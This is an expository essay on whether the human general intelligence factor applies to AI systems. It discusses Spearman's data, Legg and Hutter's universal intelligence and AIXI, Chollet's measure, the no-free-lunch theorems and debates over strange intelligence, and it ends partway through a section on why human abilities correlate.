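# Whether findings about human cognitive abilities hold for artificial and abstract agents

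## What has been found about human abilities

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have replicated this finding for more than a century, and they summarise it with a statistical dimension called the general factor, or g. The finding matches ordinary experience. Someone who can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest school-age mathematicians, can almost certainly also shop from a list and choose a sensible substitute for an item that is out of stock, and most people would assume so without checking.

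It is much less clear whether the same inference holds for a machine, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has contrasted people and AI systems on this point. AI theorists usually describe intelligence without reference to people. They describe an agent, which receives observations and chooses actions, and an environment, which produces new observations and rewards in response to those actions. Engineers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method. These definitions don't guarantee that an agent good at one task will be good at another. To ask whether the human finding also holds for another kind of agent, we first need to know exactly what the finding is.

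### Spearman's schoolchildren

A correlation, written r, measures how closely people's scores on two tests move together. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a person's score on one test determines their score on the other, and 0 means that the scores have no straight-line relationship. If someone scores two standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above average on one test, the best straight-line prediction for the other is 2r standard deviations above average. The square of r is the share of the variance, or spread, in one score that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about half.

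The English psychologist Charles Spearman was the first to build a theory of intelligence on such numbers. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, studied children at a village school in Berkshire and boys at an expensive preparatory school. He took the boys' examination rankings in four school subjects and adjusted them for age. He also obtained a ranking of musical ability and tested 33 of the boys on pitch by playing pairs of tones and having them write down which was higher. His main correlations for pitch and music cover only the 22 boys who were taking music lessons.

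| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, and they average 0.61. Musical ability correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with telling two tones apart (0.40). Psychologists now use the term "positive manifold" for this pattern, in which every test in a set correlates positively with every other across a population.

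Spearman argued that errors of measurement lower correlations, so the true ones must be higher. In the village school he had three measures of sensory discrimination for 24 children (light, weight and pitch) and three gradings of their intelligence, which covered both cleverness in school and common sense outside it. The sensory measures correlated with the gradings at 0.38 on average. The gradings correlated with one another at 0.55, and the sensory measures with one another at 0.25. Dividing 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25 gives approximately 1, and Spearman concluded that what the sensory tests had in common was the same as what the gradings had in common.

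Spearman based this broad conclusion on only 24 children. His correction divides by a small and uncertain number, so a modest error in the 0.25 would change the result a lot. His data also contained an exception. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, the corrected correlation was 0.86, so about a quarter of what each pair shared was specific to that language. He did not claim that the pattern holds for every person. He remarked that the best musician in the preparatory school was far from standing high intellectually, and that a correlation shows "only a limited and precisely measured tendency".

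### Factors, components and the hierarchy of abilities

Fifteen correlations are easy to read one at a time. A battery of thirty tests has 435, and psychologists need some way to condense them. In factor analysis they posit a small number of unobserved variables, the factors, that would reproduce the whole table. With a single factor, a person's standardised score on test i is

zᵢ = λᵢ·g + eᵢ

where g is the person's standing on the factor, λᵢ is the test's loading (its correlation with the factor) and eᵢ is a remainder that has nothing to do with the remainders of other tests. It follows that the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Spearman's table comes close to this. Fitting one factor to it gives classics a loading of about 0.96 and music about 0.65; the product is 0.62, and he observed 0.63.

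A principal component is simpler. It is a weighted sum of the test scores, with weights chosen to make the sum vary as much as possible from person to person, and it requires no assumption about unobserved variables. Researchers measure g with either the first factor or the first component. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* lists both among the usual indices, along with total scores on tests with varied content.

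In all these versions, g is a summary of data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) calls this summary psychometric g and distinguishes it from psychological g, a supposed single cause inside people that would produce the correlations. Psychologists accept psychometric g but disagree about whether psychological g exists.

Other tests, like Spearman's Latin and French, often correlate more closely than one factor allows, because they also share a narrower factor. In a 1993 survey, the American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed a very large number of earlier data sets and arranged the results as a hierarchy. Narrow abilities are at the bottom, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned) are above them, and g is at the top. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll taxonomy, now the standard list of human abilities,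 grew partly out of this work. According to *Ten things I hated about intelligence research* (Deary, 2003), Carroll found a general factor even in the data of psychologists who had seemed to question its existence.

### How large g is

Deary estimates that g accounts for about 40 to 50 percent of the variance in a varied battery of tests given to a large sample. Krakauer's estimate is 40 to 60 percent. The rest comes from the broad abilities, skills specific to a single test, and measurement error.

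The figure is similar outside rich Western countries. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (Warne and Burningham, 2019) covers 97 samples, with 52,340 people, from non-Western, nonindustrialised countries. The analysis produced a single factor in 71 of the samples, and several factors that themselves reduced to one in 23 of the other 26. The first factor explained 45.9 percent of the variance on average, with a standard deviation of 12.9 points between samples. A report on the work in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, cautions that finding a general factor in every data set does not mean it is the same factor each time, even if that is the obvious explanation.

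There is a further reason for care with these percentages, and it is purely arithmetical. Suppose that K tests all correlate with one another at the same value r. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the battery has a total variance of K. The first principal component then weights all the tests equally, and its variance works out at 1 + (K − 1)r: one unit for a test's correlation with itself and r for each of the K − 1 others. The component's share of the total is therefore

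(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If every pair of tests has a correlation of r = 0.3, the first principal component accounts for 44 percent of the variance with 5 tests and 35 percent with 15. The share falls only because there are more tests. Even if the tests did not correlate at all, one component out of five would still account for 20 percent. A factor leaves out the variance specific to each test, so its share is exactly r, or 30 percent, whatever the number of tests.

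Real data follow the formula closely. Ciobanu, Stankov and colleagues (2023), in *Multifactorial structure of cognitive assessment tests in the UK Biobank*, analysed nine short tests that 3,425 people had taken for a large British health database. Three of the tests count seconds or mistakes, so lower scores are better. With those scores reversed, all 36 correlations between the tests are positive and average about 0.22. The formula predicts that the first component explains 31 percent of the variance, and the analysis gave 31.8 percent. The first factor explained 23.8 percent.

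Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, used only four tests from the same database and obtained 55 percent for the component and 40 percent for the factor. The size of g in one British database can therefore range from 24 to 55 percent, depending on the tests and method used. Many publications quote the larger kind of figure. *g versus c*, which reports two meta-analyses on group intelligence, points out that most studies in that field give a percentage that combines common variance with variance unique to single tests.

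The strength of a correlation also depends on who is tested. Psychologists often test university students, who score high and vary less than the general public, and a narrow range of scores weakens correlations. Deary gives the example of reaction time, where quicker people tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Reviews of the literature found a mean raw correlation of −0.22, while a representative sample of 55-year-olds gave −0.49. Spearman had already noticed weaker correlations between academic subjects among Columbia University students than among his schoolboys. He thought this was because the students specialised, putting their effort into the subjects that served their main purpose.

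Even so, g is not arbitrary. When a large group of people takes two different batteries of varied tests, the two g factors correlate highly, and Krakauer cites a value above 0.95. Changing the battery therefore changes the percentage but barely changes how people rank. Comparing percentages between two populations, whether of people or machines, means little unless the batteries are similar in length and content.

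### What g predicts

Cognitive test scores interest people outside psychology because they predict more than other test scores. de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2020) summarise evidence that they are associated with later educational performance, socio-economic attainment and everyday functioning. Deary also includes success in education and at work among the outcomes they predict.

Much of this predictive power appears to come from the part of the scores that reflects g. The psychologist Arthur Jensen compared the subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used battery, and found that those with higher g loadings generally predicted school grades and class rank better. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*, which describes his result, ranks g among the best predictors of performance at school and work, but argues that the abilities left over after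 removing g also have predictive value. These are tendencies across many people, with large individual exceptions possible, and they do not by themselves establish causation.

### Two meanings of "general intelligence"

"General intelligence" can mean the capacity that lets nearly all humans learn a language, find their way around a town, plan a meal, and cope when the plan fails. It can also mean g, a dimension on which humans differ. Krakauer stresses that in psychology the term describes correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities. He adds that debates about artificial general intelligence have gone on largely without reference to that literature, and people in them usually mean breadth of competence.

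The strength of the general factor, g, in a population does not show how capable its members are. If every adult had the same score on every test, there would be no variance, no correlations and no g, yet everyone would be as capable as before. A population of very limited creatures could show a strong g on the few tasks they could do, as long as the creatures that did better on one task also did better on the rest.

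The olympiad example draws on both, and rough arithmetic indicates how much each contributes. Ciobanu and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.29 between tests in Carroll's survey, rounded here to 0.3. For someone four standard deviations above average in mathematics (about one person in 30,000), the best guess for their score on another typical test is 4 × 0.3, or 1.2 standard deviations above average. If the scores are normally distributed, roughly one in ten such people would be below average on that second test. Measurement error makes the true figure somewhat more favourable, but the correlation alone still gives fairly modest reassurance.

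A gifted mathematician can run an errand mainly because nearly every adult can, including most of those who score below average on intelligence tests. These tests seldom include such tasks, since a task that everyone passes does not distinguish between people. A strong correlation between benchmarks across AI systems would therefore provide only part of what makes it safe to infer everyday competence from mathematical talent in humans. Researchers would also have to check whether the systems have the ordinary competence that hardly anyone bothers to test in people.

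## Intelligence defined as achieving goals in many environments

An IQ score places a person relative to other people, with the average set at 100. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would also cover dogs, flies, robots and computer programs. A scale tied to one population doesn't suit that purpose, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines changes as technology advances.

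Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for common features in definitions of intelligence that psychologists had proposed. Nearly all describe an individual interacting with an environment, and most imply that the individual has a goal. Many stress learning and adaptation, which would be pointless if the individual knew the environment completely in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They deliberately left out reasoning, memory and language because they regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities. They allow that other capacities, including some that no human has, could produce the same effect.

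### From a sentence to a formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is any rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far, whether a program or a person pressing buttons follows it. Legg and Hutter could not assume that every agent understands instructions, so they used rewards to define the goal, as animal trainers do. Each reward is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible.

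Their example is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps both coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. The payout rules are part of the environment, so specifying an environment also specifies a goal.

Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those with random elements, provided its total reward never exceeds 1. An agent's expected total reward in an environment m, written V(m), is therefore between 0 and 1.

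There are infinitely many such environments, and they cannot all have the same positive weight if the weights are to add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. Human intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, yet the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. With simple environments weighted more heavily, an agent that expects simple patterns does better on average.

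Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long string of coin flips almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string will print it. K(m) is the length of the shortest program that describes how environment m behaves. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with K = 10 has a weight of 2^(−10), or about one in a thousand.

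Complexity is different from difficulty. An environment could have an elaborate hidden structure and still give the full reward whatever the agent does. Its complexity would give it little weight, but any agent could succeed in it.

An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), is the weighted sum of its expected rewards over all environments:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(m)) · V(m)

Legg and Hutter worked out how some simple agents would rank. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it does extremely well in one environment with a small weight but fails to exploit even trivial regularities elsewhere. A program that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation ranks higher, since almost every environment has some regularity that the table can capture. The program scores higher still if it bases its choices on its last two steps. Planning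 one reward further ahead also raises its score, because it can then accept a small loss now for a larger gain later.

They give no score for humans, but they suggest that people might not rank very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from human sense organs.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent that maximises Υ is AIXI, which Hutter had defined several years before the measure. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about its own situation and gives each one a prior probability of 2^(−K(m)). After every observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted what happened. It then calculates the expected reward of each available action over all possible futures and takes the action with the highest.

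No program can calculate K for every object, so no computer can run AIXI and nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Even if a program could calculate K, AIXI would take far too long to work through all possible futures. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that approximations approach the true value but are never certain to reach it.

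Practical tests therefore need a substitute for K. The C-Test, an earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo, uses a computable version of complexity that also counts a program's running time. It consists of letter sequences like those in IQ tests. The sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g, because two sequences alternate) has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the test-taker only predicts and never has to act on an environment that responds.

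AIXI's top score is an average over all environments, and other agents can beat it in particular ones. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), some agents certainly do better than AIXI on Earth, because they start with a lot of knowledge about it. A passenger would be safer in a car driven by purpose-built software than in one driven by AIXI, which would have to learn about roads from scratch.

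### How the score depends on the reference machine

A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so K depends on the reference machine. This hardly matters for many purposes, because any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program. Switching machines therefore changes K by at most the length of that program, whatever the object. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that the choice of machine also matters little for pure prediction, because changing it adds only a constant number of errors.

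Universal intelligence is more sensitive to the choice of reference machine, because K appears in an exponent. A change of 3 bits in K multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 8. Suppose two agents perform differently in only two environments, X and Y. On one reference machine, X has a complexity of 2 bits and a weight of 0.25, while Y has a complexity of 5 bits and a weight of about 0.031. On another machine, these values are swapped.

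| | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score when K(X) = 2, K(Y) = 5 | Score when K(X) = 5, K(Y) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| Agent 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.078 | 0.231 |

Agent 1 scores almost three times as high as agent 2 on one machine, but less than a quarter as high on the other. Each agent behaves the same way in both cases.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change with the choice of reference machine. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple, and they found that the order of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. Leike and Hutter later showed that unnatural choices can badly distort the rankings.

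The construction starts with any computable policy, that is, any rule for choosing actions that a program can follow. It then defines an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. The reference machine is chosen so that this environment has a very short program, which makes an AIXI built on that machine consider the environment very probable. The AIXI follows the policy to avoid losing all future reward. Doing so never produces evidence that deviating would be safe, so the AIXI keeps believing that it would lose everything, and it deviates only if it expects almost no reward from continuing. If the policy predicts only one bit in three correctly, so does the AIXI, and an agent that guesses at random does better.

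An AIXI built on one reference machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a scale built on another. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

No one has found a principled rule for excluding such contrived machines. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to identify natural machines from how easily they simulate one another. It failed because the calculation he proposed has no solution. Requiring that the chosen machine be easy to simulate on a standard one only moves the problem to the choice of the standard. The bias can also take few extra bits to introduce. Leike and Hutter's bounds imply that a contrived machine whose threat holds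 until the expected reward falls to 0.001 needs at most 10 extra bits to simulate the ordinary machine.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats that a bad choice of reference machine can prevent AIXI from ever acting optimally, and adds that extra exploration reduces the problem. Extra exploration would make AIXI a better agent, but the measure would be just as arbitrary because the reference machine would still determine the weights in the sum.

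*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments. However, it rejects giving simple environments more weight and does not accept Occam's razor as a reason to do so.

### Chollet's alternative: how efficiently an agent learns

An agent can also earn high rewards because its designers prepared it well, which Legg and Hutter accept. Critics object that a huge look-up table of precomputed answers could in theory score well, and Legg and Hutter reply that how an agent works inside doesn't matter to them if it succeeds. Their measure favours fast learners, since slow learners miss rewards along the way, but it doesn't correct for what an agent knew at the start or how much computation it uses.

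To correct for prior knowledge, the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system turns experience and priors (the knowledge built into it) into skill at tasks it has not met before. The definition is relative to a chosen scope of tasks and accounts for how much the new tasks differ from what the system has already seen, which he calls generalization difficulty. If two systems with the same priors reach the same score on a new kind of puzzle, one after three examples and the other after three million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition. The giant look-up table would do badly because all its skill comes from preparation.

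Efficiency is hard to compare between systems that start with different knowledge. Chollet therefore argues that a test should list the priors it assumes, and that every test-taker should share them. People can't set aside the knowledge they were born with, so he reasons that a test for both people and machines has to allow the machines the same knowledge. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), assumes what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a basic set of innate human priors. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on his proposal, mentions elementary geometry and number among them.

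*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach risks tying general intelligence so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the benchmark measures aptitude at those puzzles. The criticism applies mainly to the benchmark, since Chollet's definition allows any scope of tasks. But someone has to choose the scope, and that choice affects the result much as the choice of reference machine does in Legg and Hutter's measure.

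### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Legg and Hutter's measure makes sense only if some agents are better than others across many environments. Critics have argued that the no-free-lunch theorems make this impossible. David Wolpert published the first of these theorems in the 1990s. His *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) summarises them as showing that all algorithms perform equally under a uniform distribution over problems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives a sharper version for systems that learn from data. For each possible level of error, every learning algorithm has that error in the same number of possible situations.

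For example, a program is given the first two symbols of a three-symbol sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. Each of the four possible beginnings is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another. Any prediction rule is therefore right for exactly four of the eight possible sequences, whether it predicts that patterns will continue or break.

The result depends on treating all eight sequences as equally likely. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the exact condition for algorithms that search for the best value of a function. On a finite set of functions, all algorithms have the same average performance if and only if every function is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. Closure means that shuffling which inputs give which outputs, for any function in the set, produces a function that is also in the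 set. Igel and Toussaint think practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. In route planning, for example, similar routes usually have similar lengths, and shuffling the lengths at random would destroy that regularity.

Wolpert warns against reading the theorems as support for a uniform distribution, and Legg and Hutter tell their critics that they don't use one. If the sequences 000 and 111 are more likely than the other six, a rule that expects patterns to continue does better than other rules. The theorems therefore allow for agents that do well across many environments if some environments matter more than others, but they don't determine which ones should.

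### Whether human intelligence is general

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has drawn a stronger conclusion from mathematical arguments of this kind. Fast Company (2025) quoted him as saying that people are general only in the problems they can imagine, that there are many they cannot imagine, and that the concept of general intelligence is "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he claimed that brains and large AI models are general in principle, and that such an architecture could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

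LeCun and three co-authors developed the opposing view at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution specialised humans in the skills they needed to survive, and that people think of themselves as general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, although a program that plays far better is not particularly hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess by human standards, but that humans as a species are bad at it.

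They reply to Hassabis that being able to learn anything computable in principle is irrelevant, because real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. For example, a rule that turns 100 yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer has to specify an answer for each of the 2^100 (more than 10^30) combinations of inputs. Storing an arbitrary rule of this kind takes one bit per combination, which is far more than any brain or computer could hold.

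Hassabis had already conceded that finite systems must specialise, so the disagreement is more about which tasks "general" should cover than about what brains can do. Nearly all the rules in that calculation are tables with no pattern, which neither people nor machines have any reason to learn. If only problems with some structure count, humans can handle a much larger share, though nobody has measured how much larger.

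Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unfeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. They argue that an agent dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But Legg and Hutter define a scale that can rank even a simple table-learner, and a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. The argument also assumes that each task uses up its own share of resources, but an agent that learns to count can use that skill in thousands of tasks without learning it again. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure.

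Their argument is stronger when tasks make conflicting demands on a system's limited capacity. Learning to do one task better can then reduce performance on another, which machine-learning researchers call negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry will fold proteins less well than a specialist. They do not discuss how this would affect correlations. Among systems of equal size, such competition would tend to make strengths on different tasks correlate negatively, while shared skills would tend to make them correlate positively.

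They propose replacing general intelligence with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the ability to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to learn useful tasks humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly an agent acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but theirs drops the human standard, which they consider too narrow. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, so they too still have to choose how to weight tasks.

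### Chilson and Schwitzgebel: no single scale

Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes generality and level of ability as independent dimensions. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Part of the confusion about generality comes from equating it with a high level of ability.

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel go further and deny that intelligence has a natural overall level at all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who had criticised the assumption that AI progresses along a line from narrow systems through human level to superintelligence. Their argument has four premises:

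1. General intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, so it comes in degrees.
2. There are very many kinds of goals and environments, and an agent can do well with some and badly with others. General intelligence therefore has very many dimensions.
3. A single score requires a list of these kinds and a weight for each, and there is no non-arbitrary way to choose them.
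4. A real, measurable capacity underlying performance in all domains could settle the choice, but it is not clear that one exists. IQ puzzles track a wider capacity in one species at best.

They conclude that any ranking of all intelligent beings on one line is an artificial composite, and that other composites would be equally plausible.

The first premise is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, so the disagreement begins after it. In support of the second, Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that human vision is highly sophisticated, and that there is no obvious reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles. Success also depends on surroundings. People achieve almost nothing in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and a dolphin could judge humans as unfairly as humans judge an autonomous car that can't play chess. On the choice of weights, they argue that if a "Model X" gives a system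 an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a "Model Y", about as plausible, that gives a very different number. Leike and Hutter's results are a mathematical counterpart to this claim.

The premise about IQ tests matters most for applying a human finding to machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can score above the human average on such tests, and that this obviously fails to establish human-level general intelligence. Legg and Hutter had explained in 2007 how the inference could fail. IQ tests rely on the assumption that the person taking them is more than a collection of special-purpose routines for common IQ questions. That is a safe assumption about people, but a program could be just such a collection, score respectably and be nearly useless at anything else.

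Chilson and Schwitzgebel are less convincing about humans. They follow the psychologist Howard Gardner in describing the correlations between different human intellectual skills as poor. The correlations are modest, but psychologists have found this pattern of positive correlations, called the positive manifold, almost everywhere they have looked. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that a single number loses a lot of information, even about people. Their conclusion about AI doesn't require the correlations to be poor, because even a perfect correlation among people would be a fact about only one species.

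### Strange intelligence and what it means for testing

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles that of a chosen group of people, and "strange" to the extent that it differs. Dogs, for example, are more familiar than octopuses. An agent can be familiar outwardly, in its behaviour, or inwardly, in its underlying mechanisms. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI the strangest intelligence people have encountered so far, because evolution did not shape it and it lacks a body and needs like ours. They expect AI systems to be superhuman in some areas and poor in others, and sometimes to show superhuman insight and make elementary mistakes in the same area.

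Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that had labelled it correctly now labels it wrongly. Some computer scientists took such errors as proof that the programs had never learned the concepts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave in 2019, based on experiments indicating that the programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people cannot see. On this view, the errors show that the programs recognise objects differently from people, and they are comparable to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence against human intelligence.

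A bizarre failure on one or a few tasks therefore does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, and an excellent result on one task, such as an IQ test, does not show that it has a broad, humanlike set of abilities. With a person, a tester could infer something about other abilities from either result, because the tester already knows how human abilities correlate.

Under these rules, failures on many different tasks still count against a system's generality, because Chilson and Schwitzgebel define generality as success across many goals and environments. A tester who can't infer one ability from another has to test more of them directly. The rules also apply to correlations between intelligence and other traits. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that if intelligence matters morally because it tends to accompany sentience, a strange intelligence might have one without the other.

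### Why a useful score need not be unique

The best reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that a single number can be useful even if other numbers would have been equally legitimate. Governments measure inflation with a weighted basket of goods. Statisticians could defend many different baskets, but the index is still useful because most reasonable baskets give similar results when prices rise together. Legg and Hutter reason similarly when they expect natural reference machines to give similar results for highly capable agents.

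How far reasonable scales agree depends on the correlations between abilities. Suppose that two committees each choose n different tests and add up the scores, and that every pair of tests correlates at r across the population. The two totals then correlate at

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten tests each and r = 0.3, the totals correlate at 0.81, so the committees rank people in much the same order even though they share no tests. With r = 0.05 the correlation falls to 0.34, and with r = 0 the rankings are unrelated. Longer and more varied human batteries agree even more closely, which fits the close agreement between g factors from different batteries. For humans, then, the positive manifold makes the choice of weights much less important. Whether the same reply works for AI systems depends on how their abilities correlate, which is an empirical question.

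If one agent does better than another in every environment, it has the higher score under any set of positive weights, so correlations don't matter. But this never happens across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter proved that for any two agents that ever act differently, there is an environment that rewards the choice of one and punishes the choice of the other. An agent can therefore be better at everything only on a limited list of tasks that someone has chosen.

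### What the definitions leave open

All these definitions measure success, or how quickly an agent becomes successful, and none specifies a mechanism. Legg and Hutter explicitly place no limits on an agent's internal workings. Chollet takes account of a system's prior knowledge and experience but does not say how it learns.

They do not entail any correlation between abilities either, because a universal intelligence score describes a single agent, whereas a correlation describes a population. For example, two populations of three agents each could be scored in two environments, X and Y, with equal weights.

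| Total reward | Population A: X, Y | Population B: X, Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| 1.4 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.5 |
| Correlation between X and Y | 1 | −0.5 |

The two populations have the same total scores. In population A, success in X perfectly predicts success in Y, while in population B the agents that do better in X tend to do worse in Y. Someone who knew only the totals could not tell which population had a general factor.

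A very high score guarantees some breadth, but only across environments that take few bits to describe. Suppose an agent scores 0.01 less than it would with the best possible reward in every environment. Its reward in any one environment m is then at most 0.01 · 2^K(m) below the best possible. If the environment takes 3 bits to describe, the agent loses at most 0.08. From 7 bits upwards, this limit guarantees nothing, because it is greater than 1, the largest reward an environment can give. A trip to the supermarket takes far more than 7 bits to describe, so under this definition even an agent this close to perfect could solve olympiad problems and fail to buy groceries.

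Ruling that out would require knowing something about how the agent acquired its abilities, for instance that the same learning process taught it both mathematics and shopping. Humans have by far the longest record of testing, and psychologists still disagree about why human abilities correlate.

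## Why human abilities correlate

When the correlations between test scores are all positive, the scores must mathematically have a general factor on which every test has a positive loading. This factor, psychometric g, appears whatever causes the correlations, so finding it can't show that psychological g, their supposed single cause, exists.

*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) explains the difference with an imaginary man called John. If John has a better vocabulary than most people, he is probably also better than most at rotating shapes in his head. The correlations support that inference, but they don't support the claim that John uses one general ability for both tasks, because they only compare people with each other and don't measure the processes inside one person's head.

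The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes a similar point with cars in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), which analyses ten measurements of different car models. The first factor correlates positively with price, engine size, length, weight and horsepower, and negatively with gas mileage, so it mostly separates big cars from small ones. The factor is a useful summary of the measurements, but size is not a separate part of a car that causes its weight, length and price.

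A large general factor (g) is weak evidence of a single cause. Shalizi generated random positive correlations between five made-up variables, and one factor described 47 percent of the variance on average. When he kept the correlations between 0 and 0.5, it still described 29 percent. So the 40 to 50 percent that psychologists usually report for g is compatible with many causes.

### A common cause: energy, speed or a brain network

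Spearman thought that all mental work drew on a common supply of "mental energy", and that people differed in how much they had. The idea was more metaphor than physiology, and later psychologists looked for something measurable to replace it. Arthur Jensen proposed the speed of mental operations, and Hans Eysenck proposed how efficiently nerve cells transmit signals. If either were right, Spearman's one-factor equation would describe a real mechanism, in which g is a person's speed or efficiency and a test's loading is how much the test depends on it.

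Jensen explained g by comparing the brain to two electric motors that do different jobs but run off the same battery. As the battery runs down, both motors slow down together, so their performance correlates perfectly. If one motor breaks, the other keeps running. He did not think of g as an ability that people use to solve problems.

The best-known evidence against a general ability comes from brain damage. Damage in one place can ruin spatial ability and spare verbal ability, and damage elsewhere can do the reverse. Kovacs and Conway argue that this could not happen if a person solved both kinds of problem with the same ability. They are right about a shared ability, but a shared property like Jensen's battery could still explain why the abilities correlate.

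The rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century is a different problem for the idea of a common cause. Kovacs and Conway cite gains of up to 15 points per generation on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete abstract patterns. Scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. An improvement in a common cause should have raised all of these scores. Defenders of g can answer that the gains came from narrower abilities. The cause of a change between generations may also differ from the cause of differences within a generation.

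The harder problem for common-cause accounts is that nobody has found a property that explains enough of the variance. Even the stronger of the earlier reaction-time correlations, −0.49, corresponds to only about a quarter of the variance in intelligence-test scores. According to Kovacs and Conway, the condition of the white matter that connects brain regions explains about 10 percent of the variance in g. They also think that attention accounts for much of the link between speed and IQ, since people whose minds wander respond slowly.

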